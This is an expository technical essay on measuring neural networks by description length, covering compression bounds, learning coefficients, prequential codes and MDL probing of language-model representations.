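Lotfi and colleagues measured a two-part code for the CIFAR-10 labels by adding the bits for the network's weights to the bits for the labels given the network. Their best network brought the total to 8.6 KB, or about 70 kbit, compared with 20.3 KB for the uniform code, which simply lists the labels. This is shorter than the 89 kbit of the variational code but longer than the 45 kbit of the prequential code. Earlier two-part codes, which stored raw or pruned weights, did not beat the uniform code, and that failure therefore came from the codes rather than from the networks.

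The network that gave the shortest total description was larger than the one that gave the best error bound. Both criteria trade the length of the weights against mistakes on the training set, but at different rates. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds favor small networks, while in practice larger ones usually generalize better. They suspect a better compression method would remove the discrepancy.

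The compressed sizes depend on structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network compressed better than a fully connected network with the same 500,000 weights, but it lost this advantage when the pixels were scrambled. With random labels, neither network gave a bound below 100% at any slice size, because a network with a short description that fitted the labels would compress them, and random labels are incompressible. A network with built-in rotational symmetry compressed better than an ordinary one on rotated digits, but not on upright ones.

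Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of ordinary training matters. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, and many researchers believe that this noise steers training toward simple solutions. Training on all the examples at once gave almost the same bounds as stochastic training, 11.2% compared with 11.6% on MNIST and 75.3% compared with 74.7% for a larger network on CIFAR-10. They ran both experiments inside random slices, which already limit how complicated the solution can be, so the comparison may not carry over to unrestricted training.

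### What the bounds leave out

Pretraining makes the bounds much tighter. When Lotfi and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, the bound for CIFAR-10 fell from 58.2% to 35.1%. But the description here includes only the changes to the pretrained weights, because the receiver is assumed to have those weights already.

The problem is more serious when the pretraining uses part of the same dataset. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on 80% of CIFAR-10, then used it as the starting point for computing the bound on the remaining 20%. The bound was 16.6%, and the best slice had zero dimensions, so the network didn't change after the first stage and the calculation was an ordinary test on held-out images. Earlier papers had reported similar numbers as generalization bounds. Lotfi and colleagues argue that these bounds don't explain generalization, because they leave out the stage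 in which the network learned.

*Position* (2025), an audit of generalization measures, also objects to the stricter bounds. A modern network usually fits its training set almost perfectly, while the compressed network often has a large training error. On CIFAR-10, a compressed size of 1.2 KB adds about 26 percentage points to the training error in the bound, so a bound of 58.2% implies that the compressed network misclassifies about a third of its training images. The bound applies only to the compressed network and gives no guarantee for the accurate network that people would use. Lotfi and colleagues list this gap among their open questions.

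The audit also finds that the KL term stays almost constant as the training set grows. It treats this as a defect, because a good measure should reflect how the difficulty of learning changes with the amount of data. In terms of description length, though, a constant KL term would be expected from a network that has learned a rule, since the length of a rule doesn't depend on the number of examples. The KL term could also be constant just because the compression method uses a similar number of bits whatever the data, so the observation doesn't settle much by itself.

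Language models are a much harder case. If 4 bits are enough for each weight, a model with 6.9 billion weights takes 27.6 Gbit to describe, and the bound is vacuous unless there are more than 9.6 billion independent training examples. The words of a text depend on each other, so they don't count as independent examples. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, suggest treating each full context window, the longest stretch of text that a model reads at once, as one example. With windows of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), a non-vacuous bound would require about 20 trillion tokens. The Pile, a well-known training dataset, has 800 gigabytes of text, which is less than a trillion tokens.

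Fine-tuning a pretrained model for a new task requires far less information. Urdshals and colleagues cite earlier work in which adjusting 200 numbers was enough for RoBERTa, a model with 335 million weights, to reach 90% of its full performance on a task. They consider it unclear how this relates to the information in the pretrained model.

### Why the classical cost per parameter is too high

Classical statistics also has a formula for the number of bits needed to encode parameters, and it gives fewer than 32 bits each. With n examples, the data usually determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n, so more precise values aren't worth sending. This precision takes about ½ log2 n bits per parameter, or (d/2) log2 n for d parameters. Blier and Ollivier note that two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all have this overhead for large n, up to a constant, if the model meets some strong assumptions.

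For the 62,006 weights of the CIFAR-10 version of LeNet and 50,000 images, the formula gives 484 kbit, almost three times the length of the uniform code. But Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network with more than 50,000 weights, together with the labels, into 70 kbit. The formula requires that different parameters always give different predictions, and that the loss curves upward in every direction around the best setting. Neural networks violate these assumptions. For example, if a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, doubling the weights into it and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's predictions. If the weights out of a unit are zero, the weights into it can take any value without affecting the predictions.

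One way to correct the formula is to count only the directions in which the loss curves. If h_i are the curvatures of the loss in its principal directions, the effective dimensionality of the network is

Σ h_i / (h_i + α),

where α is a constant that comes from the prior on the weights. A direction with curvature far above α counts as almost 1 and a flat direction as almost 0. But curvature describes only the immediate neighborhood of a point. For example, take two weights and the loss (w1·w2)². When both weights are zero, the curvature is zero in every direction, so the effective dimensionality is 0 and both weights appear to be free. In fact the loss goes up as soon as both of them move away from zero. Urdshals and colleagues call the theoretical basis for measuring effective dimension by curvature weak.

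### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models of this type, replaces curvature with volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of all weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best. Under fairly general conditions, V(ε) behaves like

c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε becomes small. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. If a fraction V of all weight settings is good enough, specifying one of them takes −log2 V bits, so a larger volume means a shorter description. The table applies this to two weights that can each lie between −1 and 1.

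| Loss | λ | m | Bits for ε = 10⁻⁶ | Bits for ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 1 | 20.3 | 26.9 |
| w1² | 1/2 | 1 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| (w1·w2)² | 1/2 | 2 | 7.0 | 9.9 |

In the first row, both weights have to be precise. In the second row, only one does, so each further digit of accuracy takes half as many bits. In the third row, the good settings form a cross, which has a larger area than the strip in the second row. The exponent λ is exactly d/2 for a model that satisfies the classical assumptions. For a neural network it is lower and depends on the data. The *local* learning coefficient is the same exponent for the region around one setting of the weights, such as the one found by training.

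Urdshals and colleagues used λ to extend the MDL principle to neural networks. In their two-part code, the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of probability distributions, spaced so that every distribution the network can express lies within ε of one on the list. They give short codewords to distributions that a large volume of weights produces, so the code treats as simple whatever the architecture can do without precise weights. A finer list describes the data better but needs longer codewords. The best compromise is an ε proportional to 1/n, because n examples can't distinguish anything finer. The theorem states that the sender then needs

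λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

more bits than someone who knew the true distribution of the data. With λ = d/2 and m = 1, this is the classical formula again.

The theorem also describes how the best solution changes with the amount of data. If one solution has a loss lower by 0.001 nats per example and another has a λ lower by 50, the second, simpler solution gives the shorter total for up to about 670,000 examples. Beyond that, the more accurate one does. Grünwald's polynomials behave the same way, except that a single network architecture can contain both solutions.

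Urdshals and colleagues state what the theorem assumes. The true distribution of the data has to be one that the network can express exactly (realizability), and the examples have to be independent. The result is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as n grows without limit, and the bounded term could be large for a network with billions of weights. The theorem concerns the distribution that fits the data best and doesn't cover whether gradient descent finds it, so λ log n is part of the description length that the network could attain, not necessarily the length that training achieves.

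### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether λ predicts how far a real network can be compressed. They used Pythia, a family of language models that all trained on the Pile in the same order, with copies saved at many points in training. The models they tested had between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights.

To estimate the local learning coefficient, λ, the researchers moved the weights randomly around their trained values, with a pull back toward the starting point, and measured the average rise in loss. A large rise means that the low-loss region is small and λ is high. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

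To measure compressibility, they rounded all weights to n_q evenly spaced levels and looked for the smallest n_q that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats, a generous tolerance of about 0.7 extra bits per token. For each model size, this critical n_q increased linearly with the estimated λ over a large part of training, with R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect line). The fits leave out some of the saved copies of the models, and the experiments leave out everything after step 90,000, where the original training runs seemed unstable. Other tolerances gave similar curves.

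The other compression methods gave weaker results. Factorization replaces a large matrix of weights with a product of smaller ones. Models with a higher λ mostly tolerated less of it, but for the 6.9-billion-weight model the relation flattened late in training. Models with a higher λ also mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to the size of each weight, as the theory predicts. The pattern was less clear when the noise was the same size for every weight, perhaps because the weights themselves change in size during training. When Urdshals and colleagues removed attention heads, which are components of a Transformer, the loss curves were too irregular to compare with λ.

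The linear relation between λ and the critical n_q could arise simply because both rise during training. A plot of n_q against the number of training steps looks much like the plot against λ, and any two quantities that increase steadily during training would show some relation of this type. A stronger test would compare models at the same stage of training that differ in complexity for another reason, such as one having memorized random labels.

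By the paper's argument, the number of bits per weight, log2 n_q, should be proportional to λ/d, but the straight lines were fitted to n_q itself. Over a narrow range the two relationships are hard to tell apart, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it makes the agreement less precise than the R² values suggest.

The biggest difficulty is the absolute value of λ, which nobody knows for a large Transformer. Exact values exist mainly for deep linear networks, which are much simpler, and the estimation method reproduces them there. For Pythia, the estimates depend on the settings of the random walk, and the setting the theory recommends makes the procedure unstable. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. With λ = 300 and a hundred million examples, λ log2 n is about 8,000 bits, less than Lotfi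 and colleagues needed for a CIFAR-10 classifier that gets a third of its training images wrong. A language model that can recite long passages from its training data must contain far more information than that. For now, the estimates are useful for comparing saved copies of one model under identical settings, but can't serve as the length of its description.

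## Describing a network through its predictions: the prequential code

The methods so far count the bits needed to describe the weights, either by sending them or by estimating how precisely training has to set them. But the receiver can also obtain the weights by training an identical network. The receiver has the inputs and lacks only the labels, so the sender can transmit a few labels, let the receiver train on them, and use the resulting network to encode the next few. This is called the prequential code, short for "predictive sequential", a term from the statistician Philip Dawid's 1984 work.

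### The protocol

Before the first label, the sender and the receiver agree on the order of the inputs, the architecture, the learning algorithm with its stopping rule, and a random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and every random choice during training, so both parties end up with exactly the same network if they train on the same labels. They also divide the n labels into blocks that end at positions t1 < t2 < … < tS = n. Then:

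1. The sender transmits the first t1 labels with the uniform code.
2. Both parties train the network on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block using the network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it with an identical copy.
4. Both parties return to step 2 until no labels remain.

With K classes, the total length is

L_preq = t1 log2 K + Σ_s Σ_i [−log2 p_s(y_i | x_i)],

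where p_s is the network trained on the first t_s labels, the inner sum runs over the labels of the block that follows, and the outer sum runs over s = 1, …, S − 1. For example, 1,000 labels in ten classes might go out in four blocks:

| Labels | Network trained on | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 3.32 | 332 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 2.0 | 200 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 1.2 | 240 |
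| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 0.5 | 300 |

The prequential code takes about 1,072 bits in total, compared with 3,322 for the uniform code. Suppose the final network, trained on all 1,000 labels, can encode the same labels in 50 bits. The prequential regret is the difference between 1,072 and 50, or about 1,022 bits.

The network encodes each label before training on it, so memorizing earlier labels shortens the message only if it helps predict later ones. If the examples are in random order, the expected code length of a label is the expected test loss of a network trained on the examples before it. The expected prequential length is therefore the area under the learning curve, which plots test loss against the number of training examples.

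### Results on image labels

Blier and Ollivier retrained each time the number of labels had doubled, starting with 8 labels on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. Their best MNIST network had eight convolutional layers and encoded the 60,000 labels in 4.10 kbit, or 0.07 bits per label, while the uniform code takes 199 kbit. On CIFAR-10 the best was a VGG network, a standard design with 13 convolutional layers in this case. It took 45.3 kbit, or 0.9 bits per label, while the uniform code takes 166 kbit. The two networks reached 99.5% and 93.3% accuracy on test images, so in these experiments the networks with the shortest codes also predicted well. (The variational code had favored small networks with poor accuracy.)

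Blier and Ollivier saw no theoretical reason for such a large advantage, because the classical formula gives all these codes about the same length. But neural networks violate the formula's assumptions, and a simple two-part code uses bits to specify one of many equivalent settings of the weights. The prequential code doesn't need these bits, because the seed and the learning algorithm determine which setting is used.

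### Catching up and switching

Large networks predict poorly at the start of the sequence. A network that has trained on 80 photographs can fit them perfectly and still be confidently wrong about the next ones. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.001, that label takes 10 bits, three times as many as under the uniform code. On CIFAR-10, the VGG network used fewer bits per label than the uniform code after about 1,000 labels, but its total fell below the uniform total only after 5,000 because it had used so many extra bits early on. This delay is called the catch-up phenomenon. A network with a single, very wide hidden layer lost bits relative to the uniform code for the first 10,000 labels.

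One solution, from van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2012), is to switch between models. For each block, the sender picks the model that encodes it in the fewest bits and tells the receiver which one it is. Blier and Ollivier let the sender choose among the uniform code, a small convolutional network, and the VGG network trained in two different ways. Naming one of four models for each of 13 blocks takes 26 bits, and switching shortened the CIFAR-10 code from 45.3 to 34.6 kbit. A version with only the VGG network, in which the sender announced how many passes over the data to make before each block, took 34.9 kbit. On MNIST, switching saved only 0.05 kbit.

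So almost a quarter of the original 45.3 kbit came from using a large, overconfident network on small samples. However, *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) argues that estimates like the shorter length describe a particular switching pattern rather than a class of models.

### Encoding one small batch at a time

Blocks that double in size also waste bits, because the network that encodes the last label of a block has trained on only half of the labels before it. Retraining from scratch after every label would avoid this waste but take far too much computation. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, trained a single network continuously instead. The network encodes a small batch of new labels, then trains on that batch and a sample of earlier examples so that it doesn't forget them.

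Sampling earlier examples at random from a large dataset on disk is slow, so Bornschein and colleagues kept several pointers that read the stored data in order. At step t, each pointer jumps back to the beginning with probability 1/t, which makes all earlier examples about equally likely to be sampled. After each batch, they also adjusted a single number that sharpens or flattens the network's probabilities, which reduced overconfidence.

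The table gives their results in kbit, converted from nats. The ImageNet figure for the earlier prequential code comes from Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020).

| Labels | Uniform code | Earlier prequential code, without switching | Bornschein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 166 | 45.3 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 332 | – | 125.5 |
| ImageNet | about 12,800 | 4,790 | 2,780 |

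Training details had a large effect on code length. On CIFAR-10, three refinements to a basic training recipe shortened the code for a VGG-type network from 46.7 to 33.6 kbit. One refinement, rescaling the weights in each convolutional filter, saved 8.5 kbit by itself. On CIFAR-100, with a large compute budget, retraining from scratch on each block gave a shorter code than continuous training. Bornschein and colleagues attribute this to the warm-start problem, in which a network that continues from earlier weights generalizes worse than a fresh one trained on the same data.

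Greater network size did not lengthen the code, even early in the sequence. On ImageNet, the extra depth of a 101-layer network helped from the start. On CIFAR-100, making a network narrower lengthened the code throughout the sequence.

### What the regret measures

In the invented example, the labels took 1,072 bits to send, but a receiver who already had the final network would have needed only 50. Blier and Ollivier suggested that this difference, called the regret, can be read as how much information the trained weights contain about the labels. On a plot of the learning curve, the regret is the area under the curve and above the final training loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates a trained model's description length in almost the same way, as the area under the curve and above the loss at which it levels off.

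The prequential code contains only encoded labels and no description of the weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the area under the loss curve only as a simple heuristic for how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Its more rigorous measure adds up the KL divergence between a teacher network and a student network as the student learns.

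This sum is closer to a code for the model itself. Suppose the receiver has the student and the sender wants to make it like the teacher. The sender can transmit a random example from the teacher's distribution in roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, using the same seed search as CompressARC. Both parties then train the student on the example and repeat. It doesn't matter which examples are sent, so the sender needs bits only for the difference between teacher and student. *Requential Coding* (2026) uses self-generated training data to compress models.

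An experiment by Bornschein and colleagues shows that learning something can add many more bits to the prequential code than it takes to describe what the network learned. They overlaid three MNIST digits in red, green and blue and labeled each image with the red digit. Then they trained a small convolutional network on 100,000 such images, giving it only the red channel, red and green, or all three. After ordinary training, performance on held-out images did not clearly favor any of the three versions. The prequential code for the network that saw only red was shorter by about 300 nats, or 430 bits. Almost all of this difference arose in the first 2,000 images, after which the three networks predicted almost equally well.

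The networks with extra channels used hundreds of bits to learn that green and blue were irrelevant. A sender could have told them this in fewer than 3 bits, because there are only seven ways to choose at least one of three channels. The regret therefore depends on how efficiently the network learns, and it can be more than a hundred times as large as the shortest description of the fact learned.

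### A theorem about the weights

Yang and colleagues worked out which description length of the weights the regret bounds. Suppose the training inputs X are fixed, the data source repeatedly assigns labels Y to them, and the same learning algorithm trains on each set of labels. Let T(θ | X) be the fraction of these runs that end at the weights θ. This distribution defines a code in which θ takes −log2 T(θ | X) bits.

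They assume that

Q_θ(Y | X) ≥ T(Y | X, θ).

The left side is the probability that the trained network gives to its own training labels. The right side is the probability that someone who knew the inputs, the final weights, the algorithm and the source could give to those labels by working backward. If a fixed seed removes all randomness from training, the theorem then gives

E[regret] ≥ E[−log2 T(θ | X)] + E[KL(P ‖ Q_preq)],

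where P is the true distribution of the labels given the inputs and Q_preq is the distribution that the prequential code implies. The proof is short:

1. The regret equals log2 [Q_θ(Y) / Q_preq(Y)], leaving X out of the notation. By the assumption, replacing Q_θ(Y) with T(Y | θ) can only make this smaller.
2. Multiplying and dividing by P(Y) splits the result into log2 [T(Y | θ) / P(Y)] and log2 [P(Y) / Q_preq(Y)].
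3. By Bayes' rule, the first part equals log2 [T(θ | Y) / T(θ)]. Deterministic training gives T(θ | Y) = 1, which leaves −log2 T(θ).
4. The second part averages to a KL divergence, which is never negative.

If training is random, the sender also gets some bits back, as in the variational code, and the theorem bounds the net length.

The assumption fails when the network underfits, because the left side is then small. It can also fail when the network memorizes so strongly that its weights reveal the labels, which brings the right side close to 1. Yang and colleagues can't check the assumption directly, because nobody has a formula for T in a real network.

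The definition of T raises a bigger problem. Suppose that each photograph has only one possible label, which is nearly true of CIFAR-10. The imagined runs then all use the same labels, and with a fixed seed they end at the same weights. T(θ | X) is 1, and the weights take zero bits. Up to the small remaining training loss, the inequality still holds, but the whole regret is in the second term, the extra bits needed because the labels are not known in advance. The theorem is correct, but a receiver could use this code for the weights only by knowing how the source assigns labels, which is what the network has to learn.

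Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test errors. It concerns a fixed pool of m training examples and n test examples, which someone has split at random. The description has to name the split as well as the weights, and there are C = (m + n)! / (m! n!) possible splits. The bound excludes only those numbers of test errors whose probability under a random split is less than

(δ/2) · 2^(−2 E[regret]/δ) / C.

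In the worst case, the network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. A random split produces this outcome with probability 1/C, which is always larger than the threshold. So if a network fits its training set perfectly, the bound allows any number of test errors, however small the regret.

### The correlation with generalization

The evidence that the regret is useful in practice is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random subset of 15,000 images, and varied the depth, weight decay, batch size, seed and subset. They compared the regret per label with the generalization gap, the difference in performance between training and test images. The linear (Pearson) correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. For an earlier estimate of the information in the weights, based on fitting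 a Gaussian distribution to them, the correlation was only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors. They excluded networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less from these calculations.

On CIFAR-100, 99 networks gave correlations of similar strength. Three of them had a negative regret, which can't bound any description length. All three were small, were trained with heavy weight decay, and classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly.

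Some correlation between the regret per label and the gap in loss is almost guaranteed. The regret per label is the average loss on labels that were new to the network, minus the final training loss. The gap in loss is the test loss minus the same training loss. If the network fits its training images almost perfectly, the training loss is close to zero, so the regret per label is roughly the average height of the learning curve and the gap is roughly its final height. In these experiments, the last of up to 40 blocks held roughly an eighth of the images, so the network's loss on that block was both part of the regret and a held-out estimate of the test loss.

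The network encodes every block before training on it, so each block serves as held-out data once. Yang and colleagues say the regret has the advantage of needing no held-out data, but this is true only in the sense that it needs no extra images. The correlations show that networks with a low average loss during learning tend to end with a low test loss. They don't test whether the regret measures the length of the weights, and neither do the results of Blier and Ollivier, who note that the prequential code is short because the network generalizes well at every dataset size. A short prequential code therefore can't independently explain good generalization.

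### Excess description length

The regret counts everything the network retains about its training labels, including whatever it has memorized. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed a measure that counts only what carries over to new examples. The excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = L_preq − n · L_test,

where L_test is the final network's average loss on new examples, in bits. Suppose that the network in the invented example needs 0.4 bits for each new label. Its EDL is then 1,072 − 400 = 672 bits. It needed only 0.05 bits for each training label, and the remaining 350 bits of regret are exactly 1,000 times the difference between 0.4 and 0.05. In general, the regret equals the EDL plus n times the generalization gap in loss.

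Donoway and colleagues prove that the EDL is at least zero on average if no training step raises the expected loss on new examples. This condition can fail if the training steps are too large or if training continues long after the network has started to overfit, and a negative EDL is then a sign that training has damaged the network. For random labels the EDL is about zero, because they contain nothing that applies to new examples. Rules about rare inputs add little to the EDL, since a rule that saves one bit on 1% of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits.

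They also argue that a single binary label can supply far more than one bit about the rule behind the data, because it may eliminate all but one candidate rule. On average, a binary label can't supply more than one bit, because its mutual information with the rule can't exceed its entropy. If a label eliminates all but one of 1,024 equally likely rules, its probability beforehand was 1/1,024, and an ideal code would use 10 bits for it.

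The EDL is designed to determine whether fine-tuning taught a language model a new capability or elicited one it already had but didn't show. The model may fail the task before fine-tuning in either case. The difference matters for safety evaluations because someone with few resources could elicit a hidden capability with a small amount of data.

If the capability is already there, the model should learn most of what it needs from the first examples, so the EDL per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows. If training has to teach the capability, the EDL per example may rise at first. For example, a task might have 100 equally common parts that the model has to see at least once. Seeing all of them takes about 520 random examples on average, and until then the model keeps failing on the parts it hasn't seen. The model may also learn the format of the answers early, and the resulting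 drop in EDL per example can look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

Donoway and colleagues report that models with 1 to 14 billion weights showed the predicted patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. So did adapters, small sets of weights that developers train while leaving most or all of the model unchanged. Adapters fell behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable weight for elicitation, and above 1 bit for teaching. Training a model on multiplication beforehand turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and reduced the information required by a factor of 10 to 100. They give these figures as a preview of a companion paper and don't describe the experiments in detail, so I would treat them as provisional.

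### Does this show that networks compress their data?

The prequential results show that large networks trained by gradient descent can describe the labels of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in far fewer bits than a plain list, despite having many weights. But these lengths are only upper bounds on the shortest description. Better training and switching shortened the CIFAR-10 code from 45.3 to 34.6 to 31.9 kbit for the same labels, and nobody knows how much shorter it could get.

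A short prequential code doesn't imply that the final weights are a short description, because the code length depends on the whole course of learning. A network with a long prequential code can also end up computing something simple. Suppose that a network has to see 3,000 entries of the addition table modulo 97 before it finds the rule, and that until then it does no better than guessing. Encoding those entries takes about 19,800 bits, even if a 440-bit program could express what the final network computes.

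The receiver can rebuild the final weights from the message, so in a certain sense the message describes them. But this is true of any network, even one that has memorized its training data. If someone sends the MNIST labels as a plain list, which takes 199 kbit, the receiver can run the training program on them and get the exact weights. The receiver also needs all the images, which for CIFAR-10 take about 1.2 Gbit uncompressed, and enough computing power to repeat the training.

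The code length also depends on the order of the examples. Reshuffling the data at random adds only noise, but other changes of order can have systematic effects. Finzi and colleagues point out that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although in classical information theory both directions contain the same information. The sender also has to fix the order without looking at the labels, because sorting the images by class would reveal nearly all the labels. Specifying an arbitrary order of 50,000 images takes about 708 kbit, more than four times the length of the label list.

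The 4.10 kbit for MNIST is about 512 bytes, which is less than the text of an ordinary training script. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) writes the full description length as L(M) − log p(D | M), where M includes the architecture, the starting weights, the optimizer and its settings. L(M) should count when researchers compare very different learners. It also grows when someone builds facts about the dataset into the learner. This is a real possibility for MNIST and CIFAR-10, since researchers have tuned architectures and training recipes on both for years. Still, even a script of 10 kilobytes would add only about 80 kbit, which leaves both totals below the uniform code. (Like the 440 bits for the addition program, this leaves out the software that runs the script.)

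With a pretrained model, M includes the pretrained weights. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 128 Gbit, but the fine-tuning code doesn't count these bits because both parties already have the weights. The prequential length is therefore suitable for measuring what fine-tuning adds to a particular model, which is how Donoway and colleagues use it. If the pretraining data contained the answers to the fine-tuning task, however, the code could shrink almost to nothing without the model learning anything new.

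## Probing representations by description length

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every word, called the word's representation. To find out whether a layer encodes some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, researchers keep the language model's weights fixed and train a small classifier, or probe, to predict the property from these numbers. They used to judge the result by the probe's accuracy on new words, but accuracy turned out to be a poor guide. The variational and prequential codes can be used instead.

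### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a high accuracy reflects the representation or the probe. If a representation keeps all the information in the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, they built control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging this takes two steps:

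1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with roughly the same frequencies as in real text.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.

If "dog" is randomly assigned the label "adverb", it keeps that label everywhere it appears. The probe has to memorize these labels word by word, and it can only guess the labels of words that were not in its training text.

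Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using text from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with grammatical annotations. On layer 1, the first layer that takes in the rest of the sentence, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right and 92.8% of the control tags. A linear probe, which only multiplies the representation by a matrix, got 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two accuracies selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26.0 for the linear one, although both did almost equally well on real tags.

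Accuracy also barely separated a trained network from an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word embeddings into a context layer with random weights. The probe with one hidden layer reached 97.1% accuracy on that layer's output, compared with 97.3% on ELMo's layer 1 and 97.0% on layer 2.

A probe with only 10 hidden units kept 97.2% accuracy on real tags but fell to 80.6% on control tags. Training on fewer sentences also helped separate the two, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not. Researchers therefore have to search for a probe setting that reveals the difference, and they can't tell from accuracy alone which setting is right.

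*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks hardly resemble language, because a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb in them. It also argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts reached 74.48% on control tags, making it the least selective probe compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a representation can't hold information about random labels. Control labels are a fixed function of the word, so any representation that identifies the word determines its label.

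### Sending the tags instead of guessing them

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how many bits a sender needs to transmit the tags to a receiver who already has the representations. The inputs x_i in the codes are now representations rather than photographs, and the shared network is the probe.

Voita and Titov used the variational code, with a prior that prunes whole neurons, and the prequential code, which they call the online code. The blocks of the online code end after 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, up to 100% of the tags.

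The variational code penalizes a probe that needs many precise weights, and the online code penalizes one that needs many examples. Hewitt and Liang's remedies, smaller probes and less training data, were informal ways of penalizing the same things.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a setting with low selectivity. The training text had 950,028 words, and the uniform code for their tags takes about 5,100 kbit. The table gives code lengths in kbit.

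| Layer | Tags | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | real | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | control | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | real | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | control | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | real | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | control | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

On layer 1 the probe's accuracy differs by less than 6 points between real and control tags, but the code for the control tags is more than five times as long. The probe for control tags also keeps more weights after pruning. Before pruning, the probe had about two million weights. Training on real tags cut it to 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, or about 40,000 weights. Training on control tags left 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units, or about 307,000 weights.

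For probes, the variational code is as short as the online code, and slightly shorter in this table, whereas on images it was longer. Voita and Titov found the agreement between the two codes surprising and could only speculate that Blier and Ollivier's poor results came from the particular variational method they used.

On layer 0, probes predict the control tags more accurately than the part-of-speech tags, but the code for the control tags is longer. Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy is wrong here and description length is right. But the higher accuracy makes sense, because layer 0 gives each word the same representation in every sentence. That representation completely determines the word's control tag, but not whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. The control code is longer because the probe has to store a table of random tags. If a text has 40,000 different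 words and each tag takes 4 bits, any probe needs 160 kbit for the table alone. The sender transmits the table only once, though, while ambiguous words like "love" take extra bits every time they appear. With enough text, the control code on layer 0 should become the shorter one, so which code is shorter depends on the size of the corpus as well as on the representation.

### Stability across probe settings

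Voita and Titov repeated the measurements with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control tags with eight of the probes and for the real tags with the other two. The real tags had the shorter code with all ten. The online code for the real tags ranged from 163 to 173 kbit on layer 0 and from 87 to 96 kbit on layer 1.

The random seed also affected code length less than accuracy. With one seed, the probe's accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2, and with another it was 97.38% and 97.48%, so the better layer changed with the seed. The layers' code lengths stayed well apart over five seeds.

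Code lengths for control tags varied more across probes. On layer 2, the online code ranged from 696 to 1,016 kbit, and the probes with only 50 hidden units had the longest codes. A small probe is too small to store the table, so it mispredicts tags and needs extra bits to encode them. The code length for real tags is stable because every probe tested can fit a simple rule. For a property that requires a complicated rule, the choice of probe could matter as much as it does for control tags.

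### Trained and random networks

In a second experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy in which they had replaced all the weights above layer 0 with random matrices. They used seven tasks, such as naming the grammatical relation between two words (dependencies) or deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing (coreference). The table gives error rates on layer 1 and online code lengths in kbit.

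| Task | Error, trained | Error, random | Code, trained | Code, random | Code, layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 2.2% | 4.3% | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Phrase types | 13.6% | 22.4% | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Dependencies | 6.0% | 9.7% | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Named entities | 5.0% | 6.5% | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| Semantic roles | 8.1% | 15.6% | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Coreference | 7.1% | 9.3% | 51 | 65 | 60 |
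| Relations between nouns | 24.8% | 30.9% | 8.8 | 11.8 | 15.9 |

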